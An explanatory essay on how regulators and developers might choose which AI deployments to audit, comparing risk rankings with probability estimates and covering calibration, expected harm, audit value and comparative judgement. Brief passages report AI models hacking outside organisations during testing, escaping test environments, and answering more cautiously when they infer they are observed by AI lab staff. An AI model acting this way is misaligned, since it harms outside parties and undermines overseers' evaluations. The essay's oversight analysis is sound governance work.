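# Rankings or probabilities for deciding which AI systems to audit

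## Choosing which AI systems to audit, and two ways to judge their risk

An AI audit is a close and costly examination of one AI system to find out whether it has a serious fault. Auditors may test the system for weeks, read its logs and internal documents, interview the people who built it and try to break its safeguards. Organisations use far more AI systems than auditors can examine in this way, so regulators and AI developers have to choose which ones to audit. They can rank the systems from most to least risky, or they can estimate how probable a serious fault is in each one. These methods give different information and go wrong in different ways, but people can easily switch from one to the other without noticing.

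Suppose an agency oversees forty AI deployments and has enough staff to audit eight this year. A *deployment* is an AI model in a particular use, together with its users, tools and safeguards. One of the forty is a coding agent with access to a bank's live servers, another sorts incoming hospital patients by urgency, and a third answers airline passengers' questions. The agency counts deployments rather than models because all three could use the same model, and that model could do far more damage with a bank's servers than with an airline's timetable.

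Any method of judging risk has to find more faulty deployments than random selection would. If the agency chose eight of forty deployments at random, each would have a one-in-five chance of an audit. If five of the forty had serious faults, the agency would catch one of the five on average, assuming audits never miss a fault.

Real auditors are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around thirty AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team. The field also has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. And audits miss things. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce found that leading models answer somewhat more cautiously when they infer that the user works at an AI lab.

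### Who has to choose today, and by what rule

None of the main EU or UK documents on the subject contains a rule for narrowing a list of forty systems to eight. The UK documents come closest, though the EU has far more power.

In the EU, the choice falls mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots and agents. The office has enforced the AI Act's rules for these providers since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities enforce the rules on prohibited practices and transparency for most other AI systems, so the agency with forty deployments looks more like a national authority.

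The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). These measures can include recalling a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

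Evaluators may get a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and as much access as the provider's own employees have, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation's chapter on evaluations covers access and the appointment of experts, but not which models to evaluate first.

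The EU has a filter and a set of triggers. The filter is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable and may pose "systemic" risks, and its provider takes on extra duties. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, as its *General FAQ* explains. This sorts models into two groups but does not rank the models in the upper group.

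*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of sixty independent experts. The European Commission's rules for the panel require at least a simple majority of its members to back such an alert. The office can also learn of suspected problems through complaints, from whistleblowers and from companies that build on a provider's model.

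One passage in the 2025 guidelines comes close to a principle for choosing what to audit. Providers that do not follow an approved code of practice may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. This is a sensible reason to look more closely, but a provider the office knows little about may still be harmless.

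Events have prompted much of the scrutiny so far. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). More than thirty companies received requests, but the Commission did not name them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which also noted doubts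 about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

An incident is good evidence about the system that had it, but that evidence comes after the harm. If three of the agency's forty deployments have had incidents, those three probably belong among the eight it audits, and the agency still has to choose the other five from the thirty-seven that have had none.

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024), it wrote that it could not evaluate every released model. It selected models by their estimated risk of having harmful capabilities, using inputs such as training compute and expected accessibility. It called these inputs proxies and intended to replace them with something more rigorous. The AI Security Institute's *Early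 lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, also published before the name change, describes a focus on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones. The institute conceded there that this focus could miss other risky systems and that it had yet to develop a robust selection method.

Training compute would be of little use to the agency in any case, because it is the same for every deployment of a model. It cannot distinguish the bank's coding agent from the airline's assistant if both run on the same model.

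The institute has also piloted testing in tiers. Quick automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. Worrying results trigger manual work, and the most worrying ones trigger several weeks of expert attacks on the model and its safeguards. The agency might well copy this by running light tests on all forty deployments and using the results to choose the eight to audit. This plan depends on the quality of the light tests, and the institute called it an open question how far their results can substitute for those of deeper tests. If the light tests miss a fault, the agency could pass over a deployment that needs an audit.

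The institute may have a fuller rule that it does not publish. It keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and a company that knew exactly how the institute picks models could try to avoid being picked.

Whatever rule the institute uses, it can audit a model before release only if the company agrees to share it, so it may be unable to audit the system at the top of its list. The institute is not a regulator and has no statutory right of access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, urged the government to close this gap. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an operating model that depends on the goodwill of the leading companies. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not give the institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release.

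Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies are tasked with verifying the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for this approach, and lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the design choices that California makes as it puts the law into effect. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so how California handles triage will matter outside the state.

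Developers' own safety teams face the same shortage. They test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, an emerging practice described in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum. When a model crosses a set threshold, the developer adds stronger safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that models can do harm before public release, through misuse by staff, theft or their own autonomous actions. A developer's list of audit candidates therefore includes internal uses that an outside agency may never hear about. It is unclear whether any developer publishes a rule for choosing which of its deployments get a full audit.

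### One pair of questions

An agency without a rule to copy has to rely on judgment. It can ask its assessors which deployments are riskier than others, or how likely each one is to have a serious fault within a year.

Answering the first question takes a *pairwise comparison*, a judgment about which of two systems is riskier. One such judgment is that the bank's coding agent is riskier than the airline's assistant. Enough of these judgments yield a *ranking*, which orders all forty systems by risk, with the coding agent first and the hospital assistant second, but doesn't estimate how risky each one is. The *cut-off* is the place in the ranking where the audit budget runs out. With eight audits, it falls between the eighth and ninth systems, and the ranking doesn't show whether those two are almost equally risky or very far apart.

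The answer to the second question is a *probability*, a number between 0% and 100% for a defined event, such as a 10% chance that the hospital assistant has a serious fault within twelve months. The definition matters as much as the number, since two assessors with different faults in mind are estimating different things. EU practice offers a partial example. The European Commission counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a "serious incident" that providers must report, including when a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. An assessor can put a probability on that event, but the question "Is this system unsafe?" is too vague.

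There are two standard ways to score such judgments once the year is over. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match what happened. If the agency gave twenty deployments a 10% chance of being faulty and two turned out to be, it was well calibrated at that level. *Discrimination* is how well the judgments rank faulty systems above sound ones. It can be tested on pairs of deployments, one that proved faulty and one that did not. An assessor who ranked the faulty one higher in 80 of 100 such pairs discriminates well, since guessing would get about 50 right.

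An assessor can be well calibrated but bad at ranking, or the reverse. Suppose four of the forty deployments turn out to have serious faults. One assessor gave every deployment a 10% chance of a serious fault. She expected four faulty deployments and there were four, so her calibration is perfect, but her estimates don't help the agency choose which eight to audit. Another assessor gave the four faulty deployments 90% and the other thirty-six 80%. He expected about thirty-two faulty deployments, which is far too many, but an agency that audited the eight he ranked highest would have caught all four.

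A ranking can show discrimination, but it has no calibration because it contains no probabilities to compare with what happens. Anyone with forty probabilities can sort them into a ranking, perhaps with some ties, but can't work out any of the probabilities from the ranking alone.

### Who does the judging

The agency can decide whether to compare deployments or estimate each one's risk separately from who or what makes the judgment. A human expert can compare two deployments or give each a percentage, and so can an AI model that has read the files on both. A statistical model, meaning a formula fitted to records of past faults, might turn a deployment's tools, number of users and earlier incidents into a probability, but an analyst can also fit one that only puts deployments in order. The agency could use any of these six combinations. Discussions of risk assessment can easily confuse the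 two choices by assuming that experts rank things by feel and computers produce probabilities.

Suppose a trial finds that audits chosen using a statistical model's probabilities uncover more faults than audits chosen using an expert panel's ranking. The trial changed both the judge and the kind of judgment, so its result doesn't show whether the panel should have given probabilities or the agency should have used the model, perhaps only to rank systems. A fair test would change either the judge or the kind of judgment and keep the other fixed.

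The two kinds of judgment are hard to tell apart in British practice. The AI Safety Institute wrote of estimates of risk, which sounds like probabilities, but training compute alone only ranks models. Turning that ranking into probabilities would require a record of how often models of a given size turned out to have harmful capabilities.

### What speaks for comparing, and what for estimating

One argument for comparisons is that assessors find them easier than probabilities. Someone who has read the files on the coding agent and the airline's assistant can often say at once which worries her more, but would struggle to say whether the chance of a serious fault is 3% or 12%. Comparisons are also often more consistent, because two colleagues may agree on every pair even if one calls "20%" what the other calls "5%". New AI systems have short records, so a probability for one of them may rest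 on very little evidence. And if an agency has a fixed budget of eight audits, all about equally costly and about equally useful when they find something, it only needs to know which eight systems rank highest.

Advocates of probabilities can accept most of this but reply that the budget is rarely so fixed, or the audits so similar. A 2% chance of a fault that shuts down a bank may deserve an audit more than a 30% chance of one that gives passengers the wrong gate. To compare the two, the agency needs to know how much more likely the second fault is, and a ranking doesn't include that information. The agency also can't merge its ranking with another agency's, because the top deployment on one may be safer than the bottom deployment on the other. A ranking also stays the same if every system on it becomes ten times as risky.

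Probabilities also make it possible to check whether an assessor underestimated the risk overall, because they imply how many faults to expect, and that number can be compared with how many occur. If the assessor only ranks the systems, the outcomes can show that the order was wrong but not that the assessor underestimated the risk of all of them.

The disagreement is partly about what the agency will have to decide and partly about whether its assessors' percentages contain any information beyond the ranking they imply. Suppose the minister asks whether eight audits are enough or the agency should have money for twenty. The agency cannot answer from a ranking alone but can from forty percentages. If the assessors more or less made those up, though, the minister gets a precise but unfounded figure and may well act on it.

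## What the audit decision needs: an order, ratios or probabilities

The agency with forty deployments and eight audits does not need probabilities if its number of audits is fixed, and every deployment costs the same to audit and would do the same harm if faulty. An audit must also do equal good wherever there is a fault, and the good it does must not depend on which other audits the agency carries out.

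In that case the agency should audit the eight deployments most likely to have a serious fault, whatever the exact probabilities are. Write *p* for the probability that a deployment has a serious fault, *h* for the harm the fault would do and *r* for the share of that harm an audit prevents. Auditing the deployment prevents *p* × *h* × *r* of harm on average. Since *h* and *r* are the same for all forty, the total for any eight deployments is *h* × *r* times the sum of their probabilities, which is largest for the eight with the highest probabilities. For example, replacing a deployment that has a probability of 0.10 with one that has 0.15 raises the total by 0.05 × *h* × *r*.

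The proof uses only the order of the probabilities. The agency would pick the same eight if an assessor halved or squared every probability, or made any other change that keeps larger numbers larger (a "strictly increasing transformation"). This is why the assessor who gave the four faulty deployments 90% and the sound ones 80% was so useful to the agency despite his terrible calibration.

Gulati and Wunder (2026) state this result in *Auditing the Judge* for a company that can check only some of an AI model's answers before users see them. They conclude that calibration is unnecessary when the number of checks is fixed, though it can matter for other policies.

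### Mistakes across the cut-off

If the assessors swap the first and fifth deployments, the result is the same, because the agency audits both. A mistake matters only when it moves a deployment across the cut-off, and how much it matters depends on the gap between the two probabilities. If the agency audits a deployment with a 0.10 probability of a fault instead of one with 0.11, it finds 0.01 fewer faults on average, compared with 0.30 fewer if the one it passes over has a probability of 0.40.

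An assessor's overall discrimination can therefore be a poor guide to how many faults the agency will catch. Suppose two of the forty deployments are faulty. One assessor ranks them 1st and 20th, and another ranks them 10th and 11th. The two assessors discriminate equally well, because each ranks the faulty deployment above the sound one in 58 of the 76 pairs of one faulty and one sound deployment. If the agency audits the top eight, it catches one fault using the first assessor's ranking and none using the second's.

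Gulati and Wunder found the same thing in practice. They had three small open models solve mathematics problems and judge their own answers, then compared two ways of ranking the answers for checking. One used the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes, this is correct". The other used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity. For Qwen2.5 on a set of school-level problems, the two rankings separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well overall, scoring 0.873 for the verdicts and 0.858 for the probe, where guessing would score 0.5. But when only 5% of the answers could be checked, the probe's ranking caught 40% of the errors and the verdicts' ranking caught 31%. When 20% could be checked, the difference almost disappeared.

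The usual measure of discrimination does not capture this because, as Gulati and Wunder prove, it reflects an average over every possible budget, from checking nothing to checking everything. An agency that can audit a fifth of its deployments gains little from knowing how well a ranking would work if it could audit four fifths. It should judge its assessors by how many faults they place in the top eight.

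### Unequal harm

The simple result no longer holds when some faults would do more harm than others. In an example with four deployments, the unit of harm is the damage that a fault in the airline's assistant would do. *Expected harm* is the probability of a fault multiplied by the harm it would do.

| Deployment | Probability of a serious fault | Harm if faulty | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
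| Airline assistant | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Recruitment tool | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Bank's coding agent | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Hospital assistant | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |

If an agency can audit two systems and chooses them by probability alone, it picks the airline assistant and the recruitment tool, which have a total expected harm of 0.70. The total for the coding agent and the recruitment tool is twice that, at 1.40.

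Adding a second ranking, by harm, doesn't solve the problem. If the harms were 1, 2, 4 and 3, both rankings would stay the same, but the expected harms would be 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.06, and the two most probable faults would be the right ones to audit for. Two rankings determine which of two deployments has the higher expected harm only if the same deployment ranks higher on both, as the coding agent does over the hospital assistant.

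Ratios of probabilities are enough to choose which system to audit. If the airline assistant is six times as likely to be faulty as the coding agent, and a fault in the coding agent would do twenty times the harm, then the coding agent's expected harm is 20/6, or about 3.3, times the airline assistant's. An assessor can work this out without knowing either probability. If all the probabilities were half as large, the ratios would be the same and so would the choice.

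Many organisations combine probability and harm more crudely, with a *risk matrix*, a table that turns frequency and severity ratings into a priority level. The mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating. Where more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

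A small example shows how a table can be worse than chance. Suppose an agency scores probability and harm from 0 to 1 and calls anything from 0.5 upwards "high". A deployment with a probability of 0.40 and a harm of 0.35 is low on both, so its priority is low. Another with a probability of 0.70 and a harm of 0.05 is high on one and low on the other, so its priority is medium. The agency therefore audits the second, even though its expected harm is only 0.035 and the first's is 0.14. Something similar may well happen with AI deployments, since companies presumably take more care over a hospital assistant than over an airline chatbot, which would make the most harmful faults less likely.

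Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, rejects the main argument for such ratings, which is that officials are more likely to use them in a crisis because they are simple and transparent and need little data. One of his examples compares two biological agents, each scored from 1 to 6 on three properties. The first scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 count as "medium" and 6 as "high", the first looks more dangerous. But if the properties multiply, the second scores higher, 64 to 54. When time is short, Rozell prefers a very simple model with uncategorised numbers, or plain expert judgment that is openly subjective.

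These criticisms apply mainly to sorting risks into categories. A full ranking of forty deployments by expected harm avoids the worst of these criticisms because it doesn't put very different risks in the same category. But it still doesn't show how far apart the risks are, which is Rozell's other complaint.

### An open budget

The minister who asks whether the agency should have eight audits or twenty needs more than ratios. Suppose auditing any of the four deployments in the table costs 0.05, in the same units as harm, and prevents all the harm from any fault. The expected harms are 0.30, 0.40, 1.00 and 0.20, so all four deployments are worth auditing. If every probability were ten times smaller, the ratios would be the same, but the expected harms would be 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.02, and only the coding agent would be worth auditing.

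Companies that choose among investment projects have the same problem. *Components of Portfolio Value of Information* (Zan and Bickel, 2013) separates the value of information that helps a company put its projects in a better order from the value of information that lets it drop projects altogether. It also identifies conditions under which better ordering is the main source of value. An order is enough if the agency has eight audits and is confident that at least twenty deployments deserve one, but not if the number could be three.

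The agency also needs to know the overall level of risk if it wants to report how much danger remains after its audits. Gulati and Wunder give a formula for this. The share of faulty systems among those left unaudited equals the share among all systems, multiplied by the fraction of faults missed and divided by the fraction of systems left unaudited. If five of the forty deployments (12.5%) are faulty and eight audits catch three of them, the result is 0.125 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25%, which is two of the remaining thirty-two. An agency that knows only that its ranking usually catches 60% of faults can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know how many faults there were in total.

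### A rise in risk that affects every system

Suppose someone publishes an attack that works against most AI models. The attack raises the *shared risk level*, the part of the risk common to all the deployments, but leaves the order of their fault probabilities the same. An agency can therefore keep its list if a fault would do equal harm in every deployment, but if the harms differ, the order by expected harm can change.

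For example, one deployment has a fault probability of 0.50 and a harm of 1, and another has a probability of 0.05 and a harm of 8. Their expected harms are 0.50 and 0.40, so an agency with a single audit should choose the first. Then the attack multiplies the odds of a fault by 7.39 for both. Odds are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault, so they start at 1 for the first deployment and 1/19 for the second. The probabilities rise to 0.88 and 0.28, and the expected harms to 0.88 and 2.24, so the agency should now audit the second deployment.

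The order flips because a probability of 0.50 can at most double, while one of 0.05 can grow up to twentyfold. (Odds grow by a factor of 7.39 when their natural logarithm rises by 2.) If the agency had multiplied the probabilities by 7.39, rather than the odds, it would have kept the old order but given the first deployment an impossible probability of 3.7.

The ratio between fault probabilities changes little when faults are rare. If the probabilities were 0.005 and 0.0005, the same attack would raise them to about 0.036 and 0.0037, still nearly a tenfold difference. An agency that is sure all its deployments have low fault probabilities can therefore keep using old ratios. Otherwise it must find out how high the shared level now is, for instance by comparing its deployments with systems whose fault rates it knows.

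### Faults with a common cause

Three of the agency's deployments run on one model, which has a 0.30 chance of a fault that affects all three. A fourth runs on a different model and has a 0.20 chance of a fault. The agency has two audits left. If it audits the deployments most likely to have a fault, it picks two of the three that share a model. But if one audit is enough to reveal the shared fault, and the developer can then repair all three deployments, the second audit adds nothing, and the agency gets an average of 3 × 0.30 = 0.9 faulty deployments repaired. Auditing one deployment on each model raises the average to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

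Many organisations rank possible measures by priority and fund them in that order until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that this fails to reduce risk as much as possible when the risk reductions from different measures are uncertain and correlated. He says that the scoring systems used in counterterrorism, environmental protection and software security ignore these correlations, so their recommendations are generally worse than they could be. He recommends *portfolio optimisation*, which means choosing the whole set of measures together, as an investor does with shares.

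Following the list can still be right when faults are correlated. Suppose each of the three deployments needs its own audit before anyone can repair it, perhaps because different companies run them. Two audits on the shared model then lead to 0.6 repairs on average, against 0.5 for one audit on each model, so the list leads to the better choice. An agency that mainly wants to avoid a year with no findings would still prefer to spread its audits. If the two models' faults are independent, one audit on each gives a 44% chance of finding at least one fault, against 30% for two audits on the shared model.

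The case for spreading audits across models also depends on how reliably they find faults. If an audit finds a fault only half the time, and a second audit of the same model has an independent chance of finding it, two audits of the shared model lead to the repair of 0.675 faulty deployments on average, compared with 0.55 for one audit of each model. Auditing the shared model twice is better whenever an audit finds fewer than about 78% of the faults present. However, the two audits would probably miss some of the same faults, so a second audit is less useful than this calculation suggests.

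Full optimisation would mean comparing about 77 million ways to choose eight deployments from forty, which is more than any panel can judge. Durbach, Algorta and colleagues tested a simpler family of methods, called "add-the-best", on projects that benefit from one another. The chooser picks the best project, then the best one to add to it, and so on. An agency could do the same with audits that overlap. In the example, it would first pick an audit of the shared model, worth 0.9. Auditing the other two deployments on that model would then add nothing, so it would choose the fourth deployment next and reach the best total of 1.1. The agency would only need to record which deployments share a model, a tool or a safeguard, and redo the list after each choice.

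The agency could also list models instead of deployments. The shared model would then be a single entry with three repairs at stake, and an ordinary list would give the right answer. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes a similar problem with the US Environmental Protection Agency's rankings of environmental risks. Air pollution might rank high as one item, but if each pollutant had its own entry, some would rank high and others low. Hammitt sees no principled way to choose the categories. AI systems can at least be grouped in a practical way, by putting together whatever a single audit could help to fix.

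### How much a simple list loses

These examples show that lists can go wrong, but several studies suggest that the loss in practice is often small. In *Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis* (2004), Keisler simulated organisations choosing which projects to fund and compared their results with random choice. Ranking projects by estimated value per unit of cost often added more value than the expensive step of refining the estimates. Simpler rules, such as funding everything above a set threshold, were useful but not robust.

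Kantu and Durbach (2024), in *An application of portfolio decision heuristics*, tried simple selection rules on real grant proposals at a South African research institute. The rules produced sets of grants worth over 90% as much as the best possible set.

The basis for the ranking matters. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated common formulas such as "risk = probability × impact". In some cases, choosing by these formulas achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks.

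Ranking audits by harm prevented per week can fail when the budget is small, because an agency can't do part of an audit. Suppose it has ten weeks of staff time left. One audit would take six weeks and prevent 0.66 units of harm, and two others would each take five weeks and prevent 0.50 units. The six-week audit prevents the most harm per week, so the agency does it first, and the remaining four weeks are too short for either of the others. Doing the two five-week audits instead would have prevented 1.00 units.

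Cox's good results for the improved list also assume independent risks and measures that don't interact, so they don't answer his 2009 objection. A list ordered by benefit per unit of cost probably works well when audits are largely unrelated. An agency with many deployments on the same few models should be more careful about relying on one.

### Audit value

Two deployments can have the same expected harm but not be equally worth auditing, because auditors may find and fix the fault in one but not in the other. The *audit value* of a deployment is the harm that auditing it would prevent on average. It equals the expected harm, times the chance that the audit finds the fault, times the share of the harm that the developer or regulator can then prevent.

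The bank's coding agent has the highest expected harm in the table, at 1.00. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding its fault, and a repair would prevent 40% of the harm, its audit value is 0.20. The recruitment tool's expected harm is only 0.40, but if the chance of finding its fault and the share of harm prevented are both 90%, its audit value is 0.32 and it should come first.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this idea on AI answers that people check before users see them. They built a benchmark of 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and allowed 20% of the answers to be checked. They compared ranking the answers by how likely they were to be wrong with ranking them by "review value", which multiplies the chance of an error by how easy it is to repair and how much it matters, then divides by the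 cost of checking.

Ranking by risk alone left 0.605 of the wrong answers unchecked, and ranking by review value left 0.600. The lowest possible share was 0.600, because there were 360 wrong answers and only 144 checks. But the two methods caught different errors. Ranking by risk led to the repair of about 43 wrong answers, which left 0.881 of them still exposed to users. Ranking by review value led to the repair of about 102, which left 0.716 exposed.

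The benchmark is artificial, and its design favours review value. Park and colleagues created the errors and set by hand how repairable each type was. The ranking used those settings, and the type of error also largely determined whether a repair counted as possible. When they raised the settings by 0.2, the advantage of ranking by review value disappeared. That ranking also left more of the serious errors unchecked, with 0.668 remaining when errors were weighted by severity, against 0.549 under the ranking by risk. It skipped every answer that overstated how far a finding applied, because these were hard to correct automatically.

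That last result should concern a regulator because the benchmark gives credit only for correcting an answer, not for withholding it. Recalling a model from the market prevents harm even if nobody knows how to repair it, so an agency that counted only repairs would undervalue audits of the most dangerous systems.

Intervening can also do damage. In another of Gulati and Wunder's experiments, Llama 3.1 made five new attempts at each problem and took the most common answer. Across 1,308 problems, this corrected 120 wrong answers but spoiled 28 right ones. Someone who knew in advance which answers would improve could have redone 9.2% of the problems and reached 91.7% accuracy, compared with 89.5% from redoing them all. Nobody knows this in advance, so the best available policy is to rank problems by how much redoing them is likely to help, which isn't the same as ranking them by the chance of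 an error. An audit could also lead to damage if a hurried fix breaks something that used to work.

An audit can also be valuable for what auditors learn from it. Hammitt gives the example of cleaning up polluted sites, where a new method has an even chance of removing all the risk or none of it, and the standard method always removes a known share. For a single site, the new method is the better choice only if the standard one removes less than half the risk. But if the result at the first site shows whether the new method will work at nine others, it is worth trying unless the standard method removes more than about 91% of the risk. By the same logic, an audit of an unfamiliar kind of agent may be worth doing partly for what it shows about the next nine of that kind.

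### Could experts rank audit value directly?

The agency could skip this arithmetic and ask its assessors which of two audits would prevent more harm. If they answered well, most of the case for rankings would be restored. The proof at the start of this section also holds with audit value in place of probability, so if the number of audits is fixed, they all cost the same and their benefits add up, the agency could take the top eight. Assessors could also allow for common causes if the agency asked them, after each choice, which audit would add the most to those already on the list. But the minister still couldn't use these comparisons to decide how many audits to pay for.

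Hammitt favours ranking actions over ranking risks because money should go where it reduces risk most, which may not be where the risk is largest. He calls a ranking of risks neither necessary nor sufficient for spending money well. But ranking actions takes much more information, including how well each action works, what it costs and what new risks it creates. Hammitt accepts a ranking of risks as a shortcut when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce.

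People may not be good at this kind of judgment either. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 participants to divide resources among several threats to maximise humanity's chance of surviving all of them. Participants responded sensibly to how much investment would reduce each risk, but their allocations were too conservative. The agency's task differs slightly, because the harm prevented by separate audits is a sum, whereas the chance of surviving every threat is a product of probabilities. Still, someone judging an audit's value has to multiply a probability, a harm and two success rates in her head, and she may well base her judgment on whichever is most vivid.

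An order by audit value also goes out of date sooner than an order by probability. A new attack that raises every deployment's risk leaves the order by probability unchanged but can change the order by audit value, as it did for the two deployments whose odds rose by a factor of 7.39. The agency would then have to ask its assessors for a new order. If it had separate estimates of probability and harm, it could update the figures itself.

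It is still unclear whether AI assessors can rank audit value reliably, but an agency could run a small test. It could have one group of assessors rank the audits of a dozen deployments directly and another group estimate each factor separately, then check whether both methods select the same deployments. If the selections differed, the agency couldn't treat the methods as interchangeable, though matching selections wouldn't prove that either method was right.

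The table below lists the least information that each type of decision needs.

| Decision | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| Fill a fixed number of audits when harm, cost and audit effect are equal and benefits add up | Which deployments belong above the cut-off |
| Fill a fixed number of audits when harms differ | An order by expected harm, or the ratios of the probabilities and of the harms |
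| Fill a fixed number of audits when audits also differ in how much harm they can prevent | An order by audit value |
| Share out a fixed amount of staff time among audits of different lengths | Ratios of audit values, and the length of each audit |
| Choose among deployments with a common cause | The audit value of each further audit, given those already chosen |
| Revise the list after a shared rise in risk | Nothing new if harms and audit effects are equal; otherwise the earlier probabilities and the size of the rise, unless all faults are rare |
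| Decide how many audits to pay for | Probabilities, with harm and audit cost in the same units |
| Report how many faults probably remain | Probabilities for the deployments left unaudited |

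## Collecting pairwise comparisons and fitting a risk order

An agency that needs only an order can build one from pairwise comparisons. It defines "riskier", prepares a file on each deployment, and chooses the pairs to compare and the judges. It then fits a statistical model to the verdicts, checks the fit and works out which deployments it can confidently place above the cut-off. Most experience with this procedure, which educators call *comparative judgement*, comes from education, where examiners compare two essays at a time instead of marking each one.

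### One question and comparable files

If the agency asks "Which of these is riskier?", one assessor may judge by how likely a fault is and another by how much damage it would do, so the resulting order has no clear meaning. If a fault would do equal harm in every deployment, the agency can ask which deployment is more likely to have a serious fault within twelve months. Otherwise, it should ask which has the higher expected harm over that period.

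Educators often keep the question vague on purpose. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) point out in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that the method is useful for measuring qualities that are hard to specify, such as conceptual understanding. But an audit agency has to act on the order, so it needs to know which quality the systems are ordered by.

The files that assessors compare should have the same headings and be about the same length. The headings should cover what the deployment does, who uses it, its tools, safeguards, past incidents and test results. Where the agency lacks information, it should note that under the heading. If one company has sent sixty pages and another four, assessors may compare the paperwork instead of the deployments. A long file could make a deployment look worse, because it lists more incidents, or better, because it looks thorough. The agency can test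 for this by entering one deployment twice, under different names, with a long file and a short one. The two copies should be close together in the risk order.

### How many comparisons, and by whom

Forty deployments make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, but judges don't have to compare every pair. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a project in which 28 judges ranked about 350 design portfolios using 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

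The comparisons have to link all the deployments. If judges compare twenty financial deployments only with one another, and twenty medical ones only with one another, the agency gets two orders that it cannot merge. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, avoided this in their simulations by starting with a chain. They compared each item with the next and the last with the first, then chose pairs at random. For forty deployments, the chain takes forty comparisons.

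Advice on the total number of comparisons varies considerably. Each comparison involves two deployments, so for forty deployments the total is twenty times the number of comparisons per deployment.

| Plan | Comparisons per deployment | Judgments in total |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges rate each deployment once, with no comparisons | None | 200 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, usual advice | 20 | 400 |
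| Every pair once | 39 | 780 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, advice for novel uses | 40 | 800 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues, general advice | 41 | 820 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues, stricter version | 72 | 1,440 |

Crompvoets and colleagues found that it takes 41 comparisons per item before the usual reliability statistic can be trusted, meaning that in 95% of simulations it falls no more than 0.10 below the true reliability. (Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items rather than noise.) They did not find that fewer comparisons produce a poor order. The figure comes from their most demanding case, with only twenty items that differed little. A smaller margin of 0.05 requires 72 comparisons per item.

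Kinnear and colleagues analysed data from 101 real judging sessions and found that twenty comparisons per item usually gave a reliability of at least 0.8. For new kinds of material, or items that are hard to judge, they advise collecting twice as many judgments so that the researcher can split the judges into two groups and check whether the groups agree. AI deployments are surely both new and hard to judge, so the agency should probably plan for about 800 judgments if it has the resources. Three quarters of the sessions came from education, and results from judging essays may not apply to bank software.

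A comparison also takes longer than a rating because the judge reads two files. If a comparison takes fifteen minutes and a rating takes ten, 820 comparisons take 205 hours and 200 ratings take about 33. These figures don't measure whether comparing is accurate enough to justify the extra time.

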